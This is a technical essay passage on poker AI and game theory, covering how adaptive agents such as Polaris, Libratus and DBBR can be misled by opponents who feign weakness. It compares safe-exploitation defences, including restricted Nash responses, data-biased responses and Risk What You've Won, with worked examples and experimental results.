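Polaris switched strategies much more widely in the rematch. In the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* (2008), research group leader Michael Bowling says that Polaris had a set of playing styles and could choose the one that would counter its opponent. He says that people who had watched one match would sit down to play and face a completely different strategy.

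Polaris won three of the six sessions, lost two and drew one. Four of them were played in Las Vegas in July 2008 against coaches and players from a poker training site. *Polaris 2.0 Defeats Stoxpoker Team in Man-Machine Poker Championship Rematch* (Harris, 2008) reports that the program finished the first of these 5 small bets ahead, which counted as a draw, lost the second by 50, and won the others by 56 and 89.5. Over the 4,000 hands in these four sessions, Polaris finished 100.5 small bets ahead, or 0.025 per hand.

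Without the duplicate format, luck would give a 4,000-hand total a standard deviation of about 379 small bets. The format reduces this, but it would have to remove most of the luck for such a lead to be convincing. The win, loss or draw recorded for each session is even less reliable. The humans won one of the two earlier sessions, played remotely, by 25.5 small bets (University of Alberta, 2008), and a margin of 25 would have been a draw.

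Harris also writes that Polaris used an algorithm called counterfactual regret to study hands it had lost and adjust its play in similar situations, but this appears to be a misunderstanding. Johanson describes counterfactual regret minimisation as a way to calculate near-equilibrium strategies before a match, by having a program play against itself. During the match, Polaris chose among strategies that already existed.

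Bowling says in the University of Alberta's *The Second Man-Machine Poker Competition* that switching strategies "really threw the humans for a loop", and that he heard players exclaim that they had never seen a human do such things. He ran the project, so he was not a neutral observer, but the reaction fits what Laak and Eslami had said a year earlier about a mixed team.

Matt Hawrilenko, a heads-up limit specialist, played on stage in the deciding session. (Harris names Mark Newhouse instead.) In the University of Alberta's live blog, Hawrilenko says with a smile that Polaris seems to be "ramping up the aggression" as he catches up, and that the program is "kinda tilty", meaning it plays like someone who has lost his temper. He may have noticed a real switch in strategy or just an ordinary run of strong hands, and the blog doesn't record which strategy was in control.

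Hawrilenko looked for real weaknesses in Polaris. He thought it bet too timidly after the fourth shared card and missed some bluffs at the end of hands. According to the blog, he also played mediocre hands passively, which got Polaris to bluff. That is deception within a single hand, and it would work against a fixed strategy too. In his reported remarks, he doesn't describe teaching Polaris to expect a false habit so that he could exploit that expectation later.

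Johanson had acknowledged in 2007 that choosing a strategy by its past results assumes an opponent who doesn't change, so Polaris had a weakness that a deceptive player could try to exploit. But Hawrilenko would have found this hard, because he had only 500 hands and could only guess which style Polaris was using.

### Repairing a strategy without modelling the opponent

Claudico and Libratus, two programs from Carnegie Mellon University, played no-limit hold'em, in which players can bet any amount up to all their chips. Neither program built a model of the individual professionals it faced. In 2015, four professionals beat Claudico by about 9 big blinds per 100 hands over 80,000 hands, which the university called a statistical tie. In 2017, Libratus beat four professionals by nearly 15 big blinds per 100 hands over 120,000 hands, a margin far too large to attribute to luck.

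The game allows an enormous number of possible bets, so both programs had to simplify it by preparing responses to only some bet sizes. Claudico treated any other bet as if it were one of those sizes. A human could look for amounts that this rounding handled badly. Because the error was in Claudico's own strategy, he didn't have to mislead it about his habits.

Brown and Sandholm built Libratus to repair such errors. Each night, it identified bet sizes that the humans had used and its prepared strategy covered poorly, calculated near-equilibrium responses to some of them, and added these to its strategy. Jimmy Chou, one of the professionals, complained that the weaknesses the players found would be gone the next day.

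This is a kind of learning from opponents, but feigning weakness can do little to mislead it. Suppose a human spends a day making an unusual bet only as a bluff. An agent that counts his bluffs will start calling that bet, and he can then make it with strong hands instead. Libratus might compute a response to the unusual bet size overnight, but the calculation assumes that an opponent will choose the best possible mix of strong hands and bluffs for that bet. It doesn't use the fact that he has only been bluffing. When he switches to strong hands, Libratus is no more likely to call than if he had never feigned weakness.

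The humans' bets influenced which situations Libratus worked on, but their apparent habits did not determine the strategies it calculated. A human could at most waste some of its computing time by repeatedly using bet sizes that he didn't intend to use later. This protected Libratus from feigned habits, but it also meant that Libratus did not exploit real ones. If a player bluffed every time he made an unusual bet, Libratus would win less from him than an agent that learned to call those bets.

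### Tournaments between programs

Programs can play far more hands than people, so their tournaments can measure much smaller differences. These tournaments show that adapting helps against predictable opponents, though a program that adapts poorly can do worse than one with a good fixed strategy. Billings reports a set of matches of at least 20,000 hands each in which a simple adaptive program, Aadapti, lost to three fixed approximations of equilibrium. Vexbot later won all its matches against six programs, and it came close to the maximum profit against one that always called and one that always raised.

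The 2007 Computer Poker Competition had an event for programs that could learn during play. It ranked them by total winnings after removing the weakest third of the field. Johanson's group took the first two places with programs that didn't rely on learning. The second-placed program was a fixed near-equilibrium strategy that beat every opponent. The winner was a variant designed to take more from weak players, and it lost to each of the next three programs in the ranking.

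The margin between them was too small to be statistically significant, but the result shows why a tournament ranking is a poor measure of how well a program resists deception. A program that strong opponents can exploit may still come first if it wins enough from weak ones. An adaptive agent that is easily misled might do very well if no other entrant tried to mislead it.

Tournaments for language models raise the same problem. In early February 2026, Game Arena held a heads-up poker tournament in which ten models played 900,000 hands. The prompt included the full hand history and instructions to play equilibrium by default, deviating only to exploit an opponent. A model that follows these instructions well is an adaptive agent, and a deceiver would try to mislead it through the hand history in its prompt.

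But the same instructions discourage its opponents from feigning weakness, because a model that deviates only to exploit a weakness it has already seen has no reason to fake one of its own. The final ranking also can't show how much a model used the history. The organisers would need to compare its results with and without the earlier hands, as *AlphaExploitem* did with its agent.

### What a proper test would require

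None of these matches was a controlled trial of an expert feigning weakness against a learning agent. In such a trial, the expert would play some matches honestly and some with a feint, in random order, and the agent would start each match with an empty memory. The difference between the two sets of results would measure the expert's net gain from the feint, after subtracting the chips lost while feigning weakness.

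This comparison would be very slow in limit hold'em. The expert would need about 56,000 hands of feinting and 56,000 of honest play to detect an advantage of 0.1 small bets per hand from feinting, because luck affects both averages. Laak and Eslami each played about 1,000 hands a day in 2007. At that pace, one professional would need nearly four months, although duplicate deals or a method like DIVAT could shorten this.

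A trial would be much more practical in the single-bet game. The free feint against an agent that watches for 100 hands gained 12.5 pots in a match of 150 hands, with a standard deviation of about 13 due to luck. Seventeen matches with the feint and 17 without would therefore be enough, about 5,100 hands in all. An expert who had to work out for himself how the agent learned would probably gain less. If he gained half as much, the trial would need four times as many hands, but that would still take about three weeks of play instead of four months.

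## Defence by blending equilibrium play with a counter-strategy

An agent can limit its losses to a feint without knowing whether its opponent is feigning. It plays close enough to equilibrium that even a perfect opponent could win only a limited amount from it, and it accepts smaller profits from players who really are weak. How well this defence works depends on how much profit the agent has to give up for a given amount of safety.

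### A cap on the worst case

McCracken and Bowling proposed in 2004 that an agent should first choose a limit, ε, on its exploitability. A strategy is ε-safe if no opponent can push its average result more than ε below the game value. The agent then plays the ε-safe strategy that earns the most against its opponent model.

In the single-bet game, the human bets 1 into a pot of 1 with either an unbeatable or a worthless hand, and in equilibrium the agent calls half the time. If it calls with probability q instead, its exploitability is half the distance between q and ½. A limit on exploitability of 0.05 pots per hand lets it call between 40% and 60% of bets. If its model predicts that the human bluffs with every worthless hand, it calls 60%. Compared with equilibrium calling, it gains 0.05 per hand if the model is right and loses 0.05 if the human has stopped bluffing. Calling every bet would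 gain or lose 0.25.

A human who bluffed for 100 hands while the agent watched won 12.5 pots from an agent that then called everything. He wins about 4.2 pots from the capped agent. The cap cuts the agent's allowed loss per hand to a fifth, from 0.25 pots to 0.05, but its total loss falls only to a third, because it calls less often and so takes 83 hands instead of 50 to see enough unbeatable hands.

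The cap helps much more against feigned timidity. An uncapped agent got stuck folding to bets and lost 0.25 pots per hand for the rest of the match. The capped agent still calls 40% of bets, so it sees the new bluffs. After about 125 hands, these bluffs make up a third of the bets on its record, and it returns to equilibrium play, having lost about 6 pots.

The budget applies to each hand separately, so the total loss can still be large in a long match. A human who could hold the agent at its limit for 10,000 hands would win 500 pots. (Some agents instead use a budget that grows with the opponent's mistakes.)

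The best ε-safe strategy is easy to find here because the agent makes only one decision. *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies* (Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling, 2007) calls the calculation infeasible even for moderately sized games and says researchers had used it only in rock-paper-scissors.

### The restricted Nash response

Their alternative starts with an agent that has a good model of last year's version of a program and expects this year's version to play about 75% of hands the same way. How should the agent play if the program could do anything in the other 25%?

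Johanson and colleagues address this by modifying the game. In each hand, the opponent must follow the model with probability p and can otherwise play however he likes. The agent never learns which case applies. Its equilibrium strategy in this modified game is called the restricted Nash response, which is ordinary equilibrium play when p is 0 and a full best response to the model when p is 1.

No strategy that is as exploitable as the restricted response, or less so, earns more against the model. If one did, it would do better whenever the opponent followed the model and no worse when he played freely, so it would earn more than the restricted response in the modified game. Each value of p therefore produces a best ε-safe strategy for some ε. Any method that can solve poker approximately can compute the restricted response. In 2007, this computation took less than a day on an ordinary processor.

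The value of p also limits how much the agent can lose. In *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games*, Milec, Kubíček and Lisý (2021) give the bound

exploitability ≤ gain × p / (1 − p)

where the gain is what the agent earns above the game value if the model is right. The reason is simple. The agent could have played its ordinary equilibrium strategy in the modified game and been sure of the game value. It deviates only if p × gain is at least (1 − p) × exploitability. At p = ½, it never risks more than it stands to gain. At p = 0.9, it may risk nine times as much.

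### An abrupt change in the single-bet game

Suppose the model in the single-bet game is a human who bluffs with every worthless hand. If p is 0.4, the unrestricted human can bluff with a sixth of his worthless hands, which brings the overall bluffing rate to 0.4 + 0.6 × 1/6 = ½. This is the equilibrium rate, so the agent keeps calling half the time. The same happens at every p below ½.

Above ½, more than half of the worthless hands are bluffs even if the unrestricted human never bluffs, so the agent calls every bet and its exploitability jumps from 0 to 0.25 pots per hand. The calling rates in between, including the 60% that a budget of 0.05 allows, are solutions only at exactly ½.

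In this game, then, raising p changes the agent's play abruptly rather than gradually. With p at 0.4, the agent is immune to feigned recklessness but wins nothing extra from a player who really does bluff with everything. With p at 0.6, it wins 0.25 per hand from that player but loses as much to a deceiver as a full best response would.

The value of p at which the agent switches depends on how extreme the apparent weakness is. If the modelled player bluffs with three quarters of their worthless hands, the agent reacts only when p exceeds two thirds. A deceiver facing such a cautious agent therefore has to exaggerate the weakness.

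### The limit in matching pennies

The agent in the single-bet game risks one unit for each unit it could gain. Li, Handina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Safe Exploitative Play with Untrusted Type Beliefs* that no method can achieve a better ratio of possible gain to risk in matching pennies.

An agent's shortfall is how much less it earns than it would have if it had known the opponent's true strategy. The missed opportunity is the largest shortfall when the agent's belief about that strategy is correct, and the risk is the largest shortfall when the belief may be wrong. An agent that misses at most 1 − λ of opportunity must run a risk of at least 1 + λ, where λ is between 0 and 1.

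The proof takes two steps:

1. Suppose the agent believes that the opponent always shows tails. Always showing tails would earn it 1. To miss at most 1 − λ, it must show heads with probability no higher than (1 − λ)/2.
2. Suppose the opponent in fact always shows heads. The agent now earns −λ at best, while always showing heads would have earned it 1. The shortfall is at least 1 + λ.

At λ = ½, for example, the agent earns ½ when it is right about this opponent and loses ½ when it is completely wrong. Equilibrium play never loses on average, but its risk on this measure is 1 because it earns 0 from an opponent who was giving away 1. When the agent is completely wrong, its actual loss below the game value is λ.

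The agent can achieve the limit with a very simple strategy, playing the best response with probability λ and equilibrium otherwise. Li and colleagues extend the analysis to larger games and find that their upper and lower limits are equal when the game is fair and the agent can't rule out much about its opponent.

This limit applies to the worst belief the agent could hold. The agent can exploit many particular weaknesses in poker at less risk, because a hand involves many decisions and it can adjust the ones that expose it least.

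### What the blend costs in Texas hold'em

Johanson and colleagues computed counter-strategies to seven limit hold'em programs and played each one against all seven and a near-equilibrium program. They chose p separately for each opponent so that the restricted response had an exploitability of about 0.1 small bets per hand in a simplified version of the game. The table covers four of the seven opponents and gives winnings in small bets per hand. The averages in the last column come from the published match results.

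| Opponent modelled | Strategy | Against that opponent | Average against the other seven |
|---|---|---|---|
| PsOpti4 | Best response | 0.137 | −0.167 |
| PsOpti4 | Restricted response | 0.085 | 0.037 |
| PsOpti4 | Equilibrium | 0.036 | 0.059 |
| A60 | Best response | 2.170 | −0.472 |
| A60 | Restricted response | 0.582 | 0.007 |
| A60 | Equilibrium | 0.093 | 0.051 |
| A80 | Best response | 1.048 | −0.318 |
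| A80 | Restricted response | 0.293 | 0.011 |
| A80 | Equilibrium | 0.041 | 0.058 |
| S1399 | Best response | 0.118 | −0.030 |
| S1399 | Restricted response | 0.112 | 0.050 |
| S1399 | Equilibrium | 0.068 | 0.054 |

The restricted response to S1399, a fairly strong program, earns 0.044 more than equilibrium play if the model is right and only 0.004 less, on average, against the other programs. The tradeoff is harder for the very weak programs A60 and A80, because the cap makes the agent give up about three quarters of the possible profit. But the full best response to A60 loses almost half a small bet per hand to all the other programs, including A80.

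Small errors in the model also hurt restricted responses less than best responses. S1239 comes from the same method as S1399 and plays very similarly. Against S1239, a best response to S1399 wins 0.075, while a best response to S1239 itself wins 0.106. The corresponding restricted responses win 0.105 and 0.111.

None of the other programs was trying to exploit the agent, so a deceiver could win more than the last column shows. The relevant figure for him is the budget of about 0.1 small bets per hand, or 100 small bets over 1,000 hands, which is half the edge that Billings thought a master could sustain against early equilibrium programs. The agent would need about 28,000 hands to detect a loss that small from its results alone.

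The researchers then built two adaptive agents, each using the UCB rule to choose among four counter-strategies. In matches of 1,000 hands, the agent with full best responses beat equilibrium play on average against the four modelled opponents, but only because it won so much from A80. It did badly against two competition programs it had no model of. The agent with restricted responses beat equilibrium play against both groups.

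### Trusting the model where there is more data

A single value of p treats the whole model as equally reliable. In a real match, an agent sees the opponent's first decisions in almost every hand and some late decisions hardly ever. Johanson and Bowling (2009), in *Data Biased Robust Counter Strategies*, therefore give each situation its own p, which depends on how often the agent has observed the opponent there. One of their rules is

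p = Pmax × n/10

for up to ten observations, and Pmax after that. Here n is the number of observations and Pmax is a ceiling that the designer chooses. Where n is 0, the opponent is completely free and the agent protects itself against anything he might do.

They tested this on a program like Mr. Orange, the aggressive strategy that Laak and Eslami faced. No counter-strategy in the simplified game could win more than 0.028 small bets per hand from it. With fewer than 100,000 observed hands, raising p in the restricted response made the agent more exploitable and reduced its winnings. Even with a million hands, a high p improved the agent's results against the model but worsened them against the program itself.

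The data biased response did not have this problem. It was useful with 100 to a million observed hands, though 100 or 1,000 hands improved its winnings only slightly. It could also learn from hands in which the program played against itself, which were useless to the restricted response because they left too many situations unobserved.

Johanson and Bowling gave the agent both players' cards after every hand. At a real table, it would see the opponent's cards only at showdown, so its sample would be smaller and biased.

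### Does plenty of false data defeat the weighting?

Suppose Pmax is 0.9 in the single-bet game and the human bluffs with every worthless hand. After six such hands, p is 0.54, which is enough to make the agent call everything. The human needs only about 12 hands to make these six bluffs, and each one costs him nothing if the agent is still playing equilibrium.

More false data makes the deception last longer. If the human feints for 100 hands and the agent sees all the cards, the agent records about 50 worthless hands, all of them bluffs. After the switch he never bluffs, but the agent keeps calling every bet until p times the recorded bluffing rate falls below ½.

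| Pmax | Hands until the agent stops calling everything | Human's profit (pots) |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 100 | 25 |
| 0.9 | 80 | 20 |
| 0.6 | 20 | 5 |
| Below 0.5 | 0 | 0 |

The weighting by amount of data reaches its ceiling once the agent has ten observations of a situation. After that it has no further effect, and fifty observations of feigned play count as fully as fifty of honest play.

The ceiling also stops the agent from switching directly from calling everything to folding everything. With Pmax at 0.9, the agent calls everything when the recorded bluffing rate is above 56%, folds everything when it is below 44%, and plays equilibrium in between. With Pmax at 0.6, it plays equilibrium at any rate between 83% and 17%.

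If Pmax is above ½, feigned timidity still leads the agent into the folding trap. The agent's count of old observations never goes down, so its confidence doesn't drop as the evidence gets older.

Johanson and Bowling also offer a justification for a slightly different rule, p = n/(s + n), where s is a constant. It produces the strategy with the best worst-case result over all sets of starting counts that add up to s or less. This protects the agent against a bad initial guess about its opponent. But the calculation still assumes that the opponent will play the next hand with the same strategy it used in the observed hands, and a deceiver changes strategy.

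The weighting is more useful in Texas hold'em, where a deceiver has to plant false evidence separately in every situation he wants to profit from. Late situations with big pots come up rarely, so he may need a very long match before the agent has observed one ten times. In the situation where Ganzfried and Sandholm's DBBR lost so much in hand 1,006, a data biased response would have played close to equilibrium. The early rounds are much less secure, since the agent sees them every hand and a feint there risks only small pots.

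### Carrying the idea into larger games

A restricted response covers the whole game, and the agent has to recompute it whenever its model changes. This is too slow for large games. Modern poker programs instead prepare a rough strategy for the full game, called a blueprint. During play, they work out a better strategy for the part of the game they have reached, called a subgame. Many look only a few moves ahead and estimate the value of the positions beyond that.

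Hidden cards make this hard to do safely. If an agent works out its strategy by assuming that the opponent enters the subgame with certain hands at certain frequencies, the opponent can profit by entering with different hands. Safe search methods give the opponent an artificial choice at the start of the subgame, so the agent's solution has to hold up against other mixtures of hands.

Liu and colleagues combined this with an opponent model in a method called Safe Exploitation Search. The model supplies an estimate of which hands the opponent holds when he reaches the subgame. The agent then looks for the strategy that maximises

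α × (average improvement over the blueprint for the estimated hands) + (1 − α) × (smallest improvement against any hand)

In the single-bet game, consider an agent that has an equilibrium blueprint and expects a human to bluff with every weak hand. The agent keeps calling half the time until α exceeds two thirds, and then it calls every bet. The change is as abrupt as with the restricted response.

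Their guarantee is that the new strategy's exploitability exceeds that of the best possible refinement of the blueprint by at most

2Δ / (1 − (2τ + 1)α)

Here Δ measures how far the blueprint's values in the subgame are from those of that best refinement, and τ is the largest relative difference between a hand's estimated frequency and its equilibrium frequency. If α is 0, the limit is 2Δ, the same as for an ordinary safe search. Suppose the model estimates that one hand is twice as common as it is in equilibrium, so that τ is 1. The limit is then 5Δ at α = 0.2, and there is no guarantee once α reaches ⅓. A more exaggerated feint makes τ larger, so an agent that keeps α fixed can lose its protection just when the false evidence is most extreme.

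Liu and colleagues report that their method, Safe Exploitation Search, won clearly more than equilibrium play against flawed opponents in Leduc and in a version of hold'em that ends after the first three shared cards, while keeping exploitability low. When Milec and colleagues tested it in Leduc, it was almost unexploitable but won only slightly more than the most profitable equilibrium strategy against the same opponents. They were promoting a rival method, but their explanation for the small gain is convincing. Safe Exploitation Search uses the model to estimate the opponent's cards and then assumes that he plays the rest of the hand well, so it can't exploit his later mistakes.

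### Restricted responses with limited lookahead

The rival method, from 2021, computes a restricted response during play. It uses the model to predict both the opponent's cards and his decisions within the part of the game it searches. Milec and colleagues found that the usual artificial choices misjudge exploitability when an agent deliberately deviates from equilibrium. In one small example, the true exploitability of a deviation was 3, but the two standard versions of these choices gave 3.5 and 2. Their solution keeps the earlier parts of the hand in the calculation, to allow for the opponent having played them differently. The calculation therefore gets longer at every step, which is acceptable in poker but not in games with hundreds of moves.

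The agent's exploitability is still bounded by gain × p/(1 − p), plus an allowance for errors in the estimated values. At p = ½, this bound is about equal to the gain, but in Leduc the agent's exploitability rarely reached a tenth of the gain. The agent could take more than half of the possible profit while remaining almost unexploitable. When the estimates were less accurate and the opponent played close to equilibrium, its exploitability sometimes exceeded its gain.

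They also tested the version with p = 1, which has no protection, against SlumBot, a public no-limit hold'em program. It won 1.77 big blinds per hand, more than twice what SlumBot would have lost by folding every hand. But SlumBot's author had given them its strategy, so the model was exact. The result shows how much an agent can win with a correct model, but the experiment didn't test whether it could learn one from an opponent who may be deceiving it.

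*Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (Milec, Kovařík and Lisý, 2025) removed another restriction, the 2021 method's assumption of good play beyond the last move it searches. The new method uses the opponent model there too, and lets an unrestricted opponent choose among a few prepared strategies for the rest of the game.

Their clearest example is a tiny game of Battleships, in which each player hides a one-square ship on a 2×2 board and the agent shoots first. A win is worth 1 and a loss −1, and the game value is 0.25. One opponent always shoots at the top-left square last, so an agent that hides its ship there wins every game. The older method, set to exploit fully, had to look three of the opponent's moves ahead to find this, while the new one had to look only one ahead.

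In Leduc, one opponent checked or folded throughout the first round. In the second, it bet or raised, and folded only when it could no longer raise. Against this opponent, the new method won 4.2 on average and the old one won 1. Against 1,000 random strategies, the difference was much smaller, 2.54 to 2.48.

The same improvement gives a deceiver more opportunities. While the agent hides its ship at random, the opponent loses nothing by shooting at the top-left square last, because every order of shots is equally good. A fully exploiting agent responds by always hiding its ship there, and the opponent can then shoot there first. The agent then wins only if its own first shot hits, so its average result falls to −0.5. This deception doesn't work on an agent that ignores late mistakes.

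The protection is also weaker in practice than in theory. The new method produces an exact restricted response if the unrestricted opponent can choose from every strategy that might be worth playing, which could mean about 10^25 strategies on a 5×5 Battleships board. When Milec and colleagues gave the agent in Leduc poker only a cautious strategy and an aggressive one to represent its own later play, no value of p produced an unexploitable strategy.

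### Adding no risk beyond the fallback

All these guarantees are relative to an exact equilibrium strategy. Nobody can compute one for a large game, so the agent's fallback strategy there is already somewhat exploitable. Ge and colleagues therefore propose a different standard, Adaptation Safety, which requires only that the adapted strategy be no more exploitable than the fallback.

Their example is a rock-paper-scissors agent whose fallback strategy is half paper and a quarter each of rock and scissors, with an exploitability of 0.25. Against an opponent who always throws scissors, it loses 0.25 a round. If it switches to half rock and a quarter each of paper and scissors, it wins 0.25 a round, and its exploitability is still 0.25.

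Suppose the agent's fallback in the single-bet game is to call 60% of bets, which makes it exploitable by 0.05 pots per hand. This standard then allows it to call anywhere from 40% to 60%. A human who plants a false impression can afterwards win at most 0.05 pots per hand above the game value. But he could have won that much from the first hand by never bluffing, if he had known about the flaw. A feint can still help a human who doesn't know the fallback's flaws, since it lets him choose which mistake the agent makes.

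An agent whose fallback is an exact equilibrium strategy can't adapt at all in this game. With a highly exploitable fallback, the standard permits adaptations that are just as exploitable. For example, an agent whose fallback is to always throw paper could switch to any strategy, because none is more exploitable.

Their search method, OX-Search, enforces a stricter rule. It maximises the agent's expected improvement over its fallback strategy against the hands the opponent probably holds, provided that no hand he could hold does better than it would against the fallback. In the single-bet game, the agent therefore has to keep calling 60% of the time once the human has bet, because calling more often would help the unbeatable hand and calling less often would help the bluff. The agent has more freedom in larger subgames, where it can often improve a poor fallback against several hands at once.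 Ge and colleagues report that OX-Search was less exploitable and more profitable than earlier methods in Leduc and the shortened version of hold'em. Like Safe Exploitation Search, though, it uses the model only to estimate the opponent's cards, so it also misses the mistakes he makes later in the hand.

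## Defence by risking only what the opponent has given away

A fixed cap on exploitability still lets an opponent who feigns weakness win a little on every hand for as long as the match lasts. An agent can prevent this by risking only what it has already gained from its opponent's mistakes. If the opponent made those mistakes deliberately, he can win back what they cost him, but no more.

Ganzfried and Sandholm's 2011 paper on DBBR states, as a formal proposition, that an agent cannot both deviate from equilibrium to exploit an opponent and guarantee itself the game value on average. *Safe Opponent Exploitation* (Ganzfried and Sandholm, 2015) overturns this claim with algorithms that do both. *Safe Opponent Exploitation For Epsilon Equilibrium Strategies* (Jeary and Turrini, 2023) restates these algorithms and extends them to agents that know only an approximate equilibrium strategy.

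### Why lucky winnings can't pay for the risk

In the 2011 argument's example, an agent is $50 ahead after 50 of 100 rounds, in a game with a value of zero. Risking $1 a round for the remaining 50 rounds may not be safe, even though the agent can only lose what it has won, because the opponent may have been playing equilibrium all along and the agent may just have been lucky.

Two rounds of matching pennies show the problem. The human picks heads or tails at random in the first round, so the agent is equally likely to win 1 or lose 1. If it loses, it plays the second round at random, so it finishes level or 2 behind with equal probability. If it wins, it risks its winnings by always showing heads, and a human who expects this shows tails and takes the 1 back. The agent therefore finishes level three quarters of the time and 2 behind the other quarter. It loses an average of ½ in a game worth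 0, although it never risked more than it had won.

This rules out risking money that the agent happened to win, but not risking what it would have won on average, over all the cards and coin flips, given the mistakes it saw the opponent make. The algorithms from 2015 use this average.

### Which mistakes are gifts

A gift is any play by the opponent that is not a best response to some equilibrium strategy of the agent. If the agent is playing that strategy, the gift raises the agent's average result above the game value.

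Rock-paper-scissors has no gifts, because every throw averages 0 against the equilibrium strategy. Even an opponent who throws rock a thousand times in a row has given nothing away, so a safe agent keeps throwing at random. If the rules let a player forfeit a round, each forfeit would be a gift of 1.

In the single-bet game, the human makes a gift of half a pot when he checks the unbeatable hand, because the hand then earns him 1 pot instead of 1.5. Bluffing too much or too little is not a gift, because it costs him nothing as long as the agent calls half the time.

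When the agent has several equilibrium strategies, its choice among them can determine which of the opponent's mistakes it profits from. In the version with two bet sizes, small bluffs cost the human nothing if the agent calls half of the small bets, but a third of a pot each if it calls two thirds. An agent that suspects small bluffs should therefore call two thirds of the small bets.

### The running budget

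The main algorithm is called Risk What You've Won in Expectation. It keeps a budget, k, and works as follows.

1. Before the first hand, set k to 0.
2. Before each hand, consider every strategy with an exploitability of at most k. Play the one that earns the most against the opponent model.
3. After each hand, update the budget:

k ← k + u(σ, τ) − v

Here σ is the strategy the agent has just used, v is the game value, and u is the average payoff over all possible deals. The opponent τ is imaginary. He does what the agent saw the real opponent do, with the cards the agent saw, and plays perfectly against σ in every other situation.

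In the single-bet game, the agent starts by calling half the time because that is the only strategy with an exploitability of 0. If the human checks the unbeatable hand, the imaginary opponent also checks it and earns 1 pot. He averages 0 with a worthless hand, so he earns 0.5 pots per hand overall instead of 0.75, and the agent's budget rises to 0.25.

Calling every bet has an exploitability of exactly 0.25, so the agent's budget now allows it for one hand. The agent will do this if its model predicts that the human bluffs too much. If he then bluffs, the budget rises by another 0.25. If he bets the unbeatable hand or checks a worthless one, as a perfect opponent would, the budget falls back to 0 and the agent returns to calling half the time.

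The chips that change hands don't affect the agent's budget. When an agent that calls half the time catches a bluff, it ends up two pots better off than if it had folded, but its budget stays the same. The budget also stays the same when the agent calls and loses to the unbeatable hand.

### Why the total can't fall below the game value

The proof has three steps.

1. The budget never goes below zero. The agent uses only strategies with an exploitability of at most k, so even a perfect opponent can't reduce the budget by more than k in one hand.
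2. On average, the budget never grows faster than the agent's true winnings above the game value. The imaginary opponent is the most damaging one who fits what the agent saw. The real opponent fits it too, so the agent does at least as well against him.
3. Adding up all T hands gives

expected total winnings ≥ T × v + expected final budget ≥ T × v

The proof doesn't use the opponent model, which affects how the agent allocates its budget but not how large the budget is. The human therefore can't average more than the game value over the match, whatever false impression he creates and even if he knows the full algorithm.

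The guarantee covers the match as a whole, so an agent with a large budget may be very exploitable on a particular hand. Bad luck can also still make it lose a match.

### Hidden cards and pessimistic accounting

Checking the unbeatable hand cost the human half a pot, but the agent's budget rose by only a quarter of a pot. The agent saw how he played the unbeatable hand, assumed he would have played a worthless one perfectly, and averaged his loss over the two hands he might have held. In this game, the agent's budget therefore grows by only half of what each mistake costs the human.

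Jeary and Turrini assume that the opponent shows his card after every hand. In real poker, the card stays hidden if somebody folds, so the agent has to make a worse assumption about which card it was.

In Kuhn poker, for example, each player antes 1, gets one card from a king, a queen and a jack, and can bet 1. An agent that moves first can play an equilibrium strategy of checking every card, then calling a bet with the king and folding the jack. If the opponent bets with the queen after the check, he wins 1 when the agent has the jack and loses 2 when it has the king. He loses 0.5 on average, while checking would break even, so the bet is a gift.

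Suppose the agent holds the jack and folds to this bet. It can't tell whether the opponent bet the queen, which is a mistake, or the king, which is correct play. To preserve the guarantee, it has to assume the king and add nothing to its budget, so it misses the gift entirely if he had the queen. If he had shown the queen, the agent could have added a third of 0.5, since he holds the queen in a third of all deals.

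### Saving up before exploiting

Two other algorithms from 2015 use the same kind of budget but never play a partial counter-strategy. One of them, BEFEWP, plays the equilibrium strategy that earns the most against its model of the opponent until its budget covers the exploitability of a full best response. It then plays the best response for as long as the budget remains large enough.

The other, BEFFE, waits until its budget covers the risk of playing the best response on every remaining hand. Suppose a human in the single-bet game checks every unbeatable hand and bluffs with every worthless one. BEFFE's budget grows by an average of 0.125 pots per hand, and it needs 0.25 pots for each remaining hand, so in a 1,000-hand match it starts exploiting him after about 667 hands. By then it has missed most of its opportunity, and a deceiver has had plenty of time to change strategy.

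BEFEWP's full best response is much easier to compute than the best strategy within a given limit on exploitability. Jeary and Turrini suggest that this may make their version of BEFEWP preferable in large games.

### Tests in enlarged Kuhn poker

Jeary and Turrini tested their versions of the three algorithms in Kuhn poker with six cards instead of three. Their agent played first, a disadvantage of about 0.061 antes per hand. It played 40,000 matches of 1,000 hands against each of four kinds of opponent from the 2015 paper.

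One opponent acts at random. Another keeps its action probabilities within 0.2 of near-equilibrium values at each decision, and a third plays a near-equilibrium strategy. The fourth is a crude deceiver that acts at random for 100 hands and then plays a full best response for the next 900.

The table shows how many antes the agent won above the game value in a 1,000-hand match, starting from a near-exact equilibrium strategy.

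| Agent's method | Random opponent | Slightly flawed opponent | Opponent who switches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed equilibrium strategy | 202 | 24 | 20 |
| Risk What You've Won | 331 | 25 | 26 |
| Exploit fully when affordable | 263 | 25 | 21 |
| Save for the end | 233 | 24 | 19 |

The deceiver finished below the game value against every method. Against the fixed strategy, he lost about 20 antes over his 100 random hands and had no way to win them back. He did even worse against Risk What You've Won, which exploited his random play while it lasted and kept some of the extra profit afterwards. Saving for the end was the least successful method against him because the agent risked its savings on an outdated model.

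The algorithms gained almost nothing over fixed play against the slightly flawed opponent, and there was nothing to gain against the near-equilibrium player. Jeary and Turrini overstate their results when they say that their versions of Risk What You've Won and BEFEWP help significantly against all opponents.

Risk What You've Won was also tested in a three-card game with four bet sizes, where it finished 58 antes above the game value against the deceiver. The published figure for the fixed strategy is 38, but this looks too high. The fixed strategy's average against the random opponent implies a gain of about 29 antes over the first 100 hands, after which a perfect opponent should hold it to the game value. Risk What You've Won did much better than the fixed strategy whichever figure is correct.

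These tests favour the agent because it sees the opponent's card after every hand, and because the deceiver feigns weakness by playing randomly, which includes a lot of gifts. No deceiver in these tests feigned weakness without making gifts, although the proof also covers that case.

### What happens to each kind of feint

Neither feigned recklessness nor feigned timidity is a gift in the single-bet game, so the safe agent's budget stays at 0 and it keeps calling half the time. The human earns 0.75 pots per hand both before and after the switch. Tracking the threshold at which the agent changes its play, which earned the maximum against follow-the-leader, also earns him nothing extra against the safe agent.

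If the human plays backwards, checking unbeatable hands and bluffing with worthless ones, the safe agent's budget reaches 0.25 pots after about two hands, and it starts calling every bet. From then on the human averages 0, because he wins 1 pot with each unbeatable hand and loses 1 with each bluff. After 100 hands he is about 74 pots below the game value, and the agent's budget is about 25 pots. He can win back those 25 pots at 0.25 per hand, and then the agent returns to equilibrium.

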